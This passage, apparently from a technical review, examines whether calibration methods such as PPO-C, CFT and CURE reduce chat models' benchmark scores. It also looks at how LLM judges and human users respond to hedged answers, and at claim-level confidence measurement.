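PPO-C's 13.7% is about 69 wins, a difference of four or five prompts from plain PPO. Using the same prompts for both models makes the comparison somewhat more precise, because only prompts with different verdicts affect the gap. If there were 60 such prompts, the margin of error on the difference would still be about three points. The comparison would very probably have detected a five-point loss, which would erase PPO's whole gain, but it could easily have missed a two-point loss, which would be over 40% of that gain.

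MT-Bench is also imprecise. If the gap between two models' grades varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error on the average gap over 80 questions is about 0.3 points, which is larger than PPO-C's deficit of 0.13 on Llama.

In side experiments, Leng and colleagues also report MT-Bench scores for 14 corrected versions of the Llama PPO model, including variants that failed to improve calibration. All 14 beat the SFT model, but ten scored below plain PPO, and the average was 7.90. At face value, the corrections removed about 15% of PPO's gain on this test. This evidence is weak because every comparison uses the same 80 questions and the same single run of plain PPO, which may have scored high by chance.

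The results of strengthening PPO-C's correction support the same conclusion. The last column shows the average ECE over the six question sets with direct answers, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Llama 3 8B | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard (%) | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 8.00 | 14.6 | 0.411 |
| PPO-C, $w = 0.5$ | 8.03 | 14.7 | 0.410 |
| PPO-C, $w = 1$ | 7.91 | 13.8 | 0.370 |
| PPO-C, $w = 2$ | 7.87 | 13.7 | 0.334 |

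At the weakest setting, PPO-C kept its chat scores but hardly changed calibration. As $w$ rose, calibration improved and both chat scores fell, which Leng and colleagues describe as a trade-off. The MT-Bench score of their PPO-C variant, which uses a different formula, also fell, from 8.05 at $w = 0.5$ to 7.76 at $w = 1$. Each change in chat score is within the noise, so the evidence for a real trade-off is that the changes all go in the same direction.

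PPO-M's MT-Bench chat score fell as more of the single-turn training prompts included a request for a rating, from 8.05 at a quarter of the prompts to 7.88 at half and 7.74 at 100%. Calibration didn't improve consistently, so there was no reason to go above a quarter. Leng and colleagues suspect that repeating one instruction makes the training prompts less varied, and they explain the control's lower Llama scores the same way. But repetition can't be the whole explanation for the control, because PPO-M trained on the same prompts and scored 8.05. At 100%, training also includes no single-turn replies without a rating, which may matter more.

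### Head-to-head results after fine-tuning

Calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) trains a chat model on thousands of one-letter answers, so it might seem more likely to harm conversation quality. Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each repaired model's AlpacaEval answers with the original model's. They also ran the standard AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the reference, and Arena-Hard, with GPT-4 as the reference and GPT-4o as the judge. All figures are win rates in percent. Each of the last two columns lists results for the original model, CFT and regularized CFT, in that order.

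| Model | CFT against original | Regularized CFT against original | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu (8B) | 51.7 | 46.8 | 21.4, 22.6, 19.6 | 44.6, 45.0, 43.6 |
| Vicuna (7B) | 46.5 | 50.4 | 2.6, 2.6, 3.6 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Olmo 2 (7B) | 62.5 | 46.1 | 24.2, 22.9, 23.1 | 19.4, 19.2, 20.2 |
| Mistral (7B) | 47.0 | 49.8 | 26.0, 26.8, 25.2 | 18.9, 18.3, 18.0 |

The repaired models lost five of the eight direct comparisons. Two of those losses, CFT on Vicuna and regularized CFT on Olmo 2, fall just outside the margin of error, which is about 3.5 points for a win rate near 50% on 805 prompts. Xiao and colleagues call the results statistical parity, but the example they give, Vicuna's 50.4%, is one of the closest to 50%. Regularized CFT averaged 48.3% over the four models. CFT averaged 51.9%, or 48.4% without Olmo 2.

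Olmo 2's win rate of 62.5% is far too high to be chance, but the same model did slightly worse than the original on both of the other tests. Longer answers could explain the high win rate, since the judge tends to favor them, but the published table doesn't list answer lengths. Vicuna's three identical scores on Arena-Hard don't show that CFT preserved conversation quality, because the model wins only about five of the 500 prompts and its score had almost no room to fall.

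Another test, which uses no judge, counts how often a model gives the preferred answer the higher probability in pairs of ready-made answers from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. CFT raised this share slightly in every model, such as from 73.0% to 74.6% for Tulu. The test shows whether a model still ranks answers roughly as the preference labels do, but not whether it writes good ones. It also multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which favors short answers. That may be why Vicuna gives the preferred answer the higher probability only 23% of the time, far below chance.

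On this evidence, neither the reward corrections nor CFT ruined a chat model's conversation quality, but it is quite possible that either one lowers the win rate by one or two points.

### Ordinary chat and calibrated chat

A steady chat score could also mean that the correction did not affect the chat responses. The appendix to Leng and colleagues' paper includes evaluation prompts that ask for a confidence rating for the six question sets but not for MT-Bench or Arena-Hard, so the models presumably answered those two benchmarks without giving a rating, as they would in everyday use.

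The scores therefore show that learning to give lower ratings on request did little harm to replies that contain no rating, but not that those replies became better calibrated. A model might rate its confidence 6 out of 10 when asked, yet still write "the museum opens at nine" as a plain fact when nobody asks for a rating. PPO-C in particular does nothing to discourage this, because it leaves the reward unchanged for prompts that don't request a rating.

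The evidence on CFT has a similar gap, because Xiao and colleagues measured calibration only on multiple-choice options and left free-form text to future work. To show that calibration preserves chat quality, a study would have to measure both on the same replies.

### LLM judges mark down hedged answers

If a correction did reach ordinary replies, the model would write "probably" and "I'm not sure" more often, and the benchmark might give it a lower score for that. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests this with a benchmark called EMBER. GPT-4o inserted common hedges or expressions of certainty into answers whose correctness was already known, and people checked that the results read naturally. The edits didn't change the facts in each answer, so they shouldn't have changed a sound judge's verdict.

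In the first task, the judge saw a question, a reference answer and one answer to grade. In the second, it saw two answers to an instruction and had to pick the correct one. The table shows the results when the correct answer contained a hedge. The first task's figures are for correct answers written by GPT-4.

| Judge | Accepted a correct answer: plain → hedged (%) | Picked the correct answer of two: both plain → correct one hedged (%) |
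|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 → 47.8 | 77.0 → 46.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 → 91.8 | 88.5 → 72.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 → 77.4 | 77.3 → 58.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 → 88.5 | 92.9 → 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 → 73.7 | 93.3 → 88.3 |

GPT-4o rejected many more correct answers when they contained a hedge, even though it was given the reference answer. GPT-4 Turbo didn't show this bias in the first task but did in the second, which is closer to how Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval work. Expressions of certainty also lowered scores, though usually by less. Changing the judge's instructions reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

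The penalty for hedging can be much larger when no answer is clearly wrong. In a third experiment, Llama 3 70B compared ordinary answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo and preferred GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. That fell to 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers.

The effect on a chat benchmark depends on how often the corrected model hedges. Suppose it adds a hedge to a fifth of its replies. If the penalty for each hedge is the same as with GPT-4o in the two-answer task, the win rate falls by about one point, too little to notice on 500 prompts. If the penalty is the same as in the third experiment, the win rate falls by about seven points, and the correction looks like a failure. Neither number would measure whether the hedges were in the right places. A fairer test would strip the hedges from both models' replies before judging them, then check separately whether the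 hedged statements were wrong more often than the plain ones.

Human judges did much better in a small study in the same paper. Nine people graded answers from the first task, with three people and 100 answers for each type of wording. Their accuracy was 87.3% on both plain answers and answers with expressions of certainty, and 87.0% on hedged ones. But they had reference answers, so this shows that people can ignore a hedge when they check a fact against a key. It doesn't show which of two chat replies they would prefer. In Zhou and colleagues' preference data, raters had no key and slightly favored plain texts over hedged ones.

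### How people respond to expressed doubt

A reply that a benchmark judge rates lower might still serve the user better if it stops them from acting on an error.

People respond to a system's confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 participants rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7. The average was about 5.9 when the AI system's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Whether the advice was correct made a smaller difference, about 0.14 points, so participants had some sense of when it was bad.

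It is less clear whether this leads to better decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews a study in which Zhang and colleagues showed users a confidence score with each recommendation. Users accepted high-confidence recommendations more often, as intended, but their decisions didn't improve, because the cases that were hard for the system were also hard for them. In other work the paper reviews, hedging made users less confident and less willing to accept answers, but no more accurate.

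Hedging can fail in this way when the hedges are in the wrong places. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 70 of them right. As in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, users rely on 90% of plain answers and 10% of hedged ones. The model can hedge on nothing, on 30 answers chosen at random, or on exactly the 30 wrong ones:

| Hedges | Right answers relied on | Wrong answers relied on | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
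| None | 63 | 27 | 70% |
| 30 at random | 46 | 20 | 70% |
| On the 30 wrong answers | 63 | 3 | 95% |

Random hedging makes users more cautious, but the answers they rely on are no better than before. A correction that lowers ECE without raising AUROC would have much the same effect. The correction might still be worthwhile if errors have serious consequences, but users would also ignore some good answers.

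Evidence is mixed on whether people like models to express doubt. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) mentions users' preference for certain-sounding responses as a possible reason models rarely hedge. It also cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which medium levels of uncertainty increased trust. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites that study and one by Kim and colleagues as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve trust, satisfaction and task accuracy. If that holds for everyday chat, a well-calibrated model needn't be less pleasant to use. But on many tests the corrected models' AUROCs are only 0.5 to 0.6, which is far from reliable.

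### Confidence in each claim of a long answer

A single confidence score is hard to interpret when a reply is long. Suppose a biography contains ten claims, each with a 90% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. A reader who saw only "35%" might throw away a mostly accurate biography, while showing only "90%" might hide the fact that it probably contains an error.

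Researchers can instead measure calibration claim by claim. They split the reply into short statements that can be checked separately, such as one giving a person's place of birth. Each claim gets its own confidence, and a checker marks the claim right or wrong. ECE, the Brier score and AUROC then work as they do for short answers. The checker is usually another language model, sometimes with access to search results, so its mistakes also affect the measured calibration error.

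*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this to the steps of mathematics solutions, training Qwen3 models on whether the final answer was right. This requires a rule for combining the confidences of the individual claims. Taking the lowest confidence worked better for judging single claims, while multiplying them gave a better-calibrated confidence in the whole solution. The leading models tested had lower calibration errors than the trained models, but only because more of their claims were right. The leading models' accuracy barely varied with their stated confidence.

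In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) worked on factual prose, which is closer to ordinary conversation. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a finished chat model. Their method, CURE, teaches the model to reason about a request, list the claims it could make, and give each a confidence from 0 to 1. After preparatory training on this format, CURE trains confidence and accuracy in separate stages.

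For the confidence stage, an automatic checker compares each claim with search results. A larger Llama model then rewrites the confidences, raising them for supported claims and lowering them for unsupported ones. DPO trains the model to prefer the rewritten version. The two versions differ only in their confidences and the reasoning behind them, so the model learns from those differences.

The accuracy stage uses GRPO, with a reward of

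$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}(z_k - 0.6),$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right claim earns 0.4 and a wrong one loses 0.6, so adding a claim pays only if its chance of being right is above 60%. This reward trains only the words of the claims and leaves the confidences alone. Further checks stop the model from collecting points with true but irrelevant facts.

Liu and Wang also tried putting both goals into one reward by adding a Brier term for each claim. These are the results on FactBench, a set of factual requests:

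| Training | Claims that were right (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| After preparatory training | 78.1 | 0.157 | 0.605 |
| Both goals in one reward (best version) | 83.9 | 0.143 | 0.621 |
| Confidence first, then accuracy | 84.4 | 0.136 | 0.667 |

The single reward raised accuracy almost as much as the separate stages did, but its confidences were less informative. In the standard version, about 95% of them were above 0.9. This problem barely shows up in ECE because most of the claims were right. Liu and Wang attribute it to GRPO comparing whole responses. Two responses to the same request contain different claims, so the difference in reward depends mostly on which claims were right and little on how well the confidences fit.

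The share of correct claims also rose on other tests, from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact and from 45.7% to 65.9% on a set of biographies. But on the biographies, ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.189 and AUROC fell slightly, from 0.691 to 0.676. Liu and Wang explain that the original model assigned low confidence to almost everything and was usually wrong. That could account for its low ECE, but uniformly low confidence would give an AUROC near 0.5, not 0.691. The comparison also isn't exact, because the original model's confidence came from token probabilities and CURE's came from the numbers it stated.

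With a confidence score for each claim instead of a single number, a developer can have the model drop every claim below some threshold and write its reply from the rest, with the confidence printed beside each remaining claim. A higher threshold makes the reply more accurate but leaves out more of what the user wanted to know. On FactRBench, which lists the facts a good answer should contain, CURE covered about as many of them as the original model at suitable settings, so its accuracy didn't come simply from saying less.

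But accuracy and coverage are only part of conversation quality. Liu and Wang's main experiments don't include MT-Bench, Arena-Hard or a comparison by human readers. A biography with a confidence score after every fact may be more trustworthy but also more tiresome to read. An LLM judge that gives hedged answers lower scores would be a poor way to find out which matters more.
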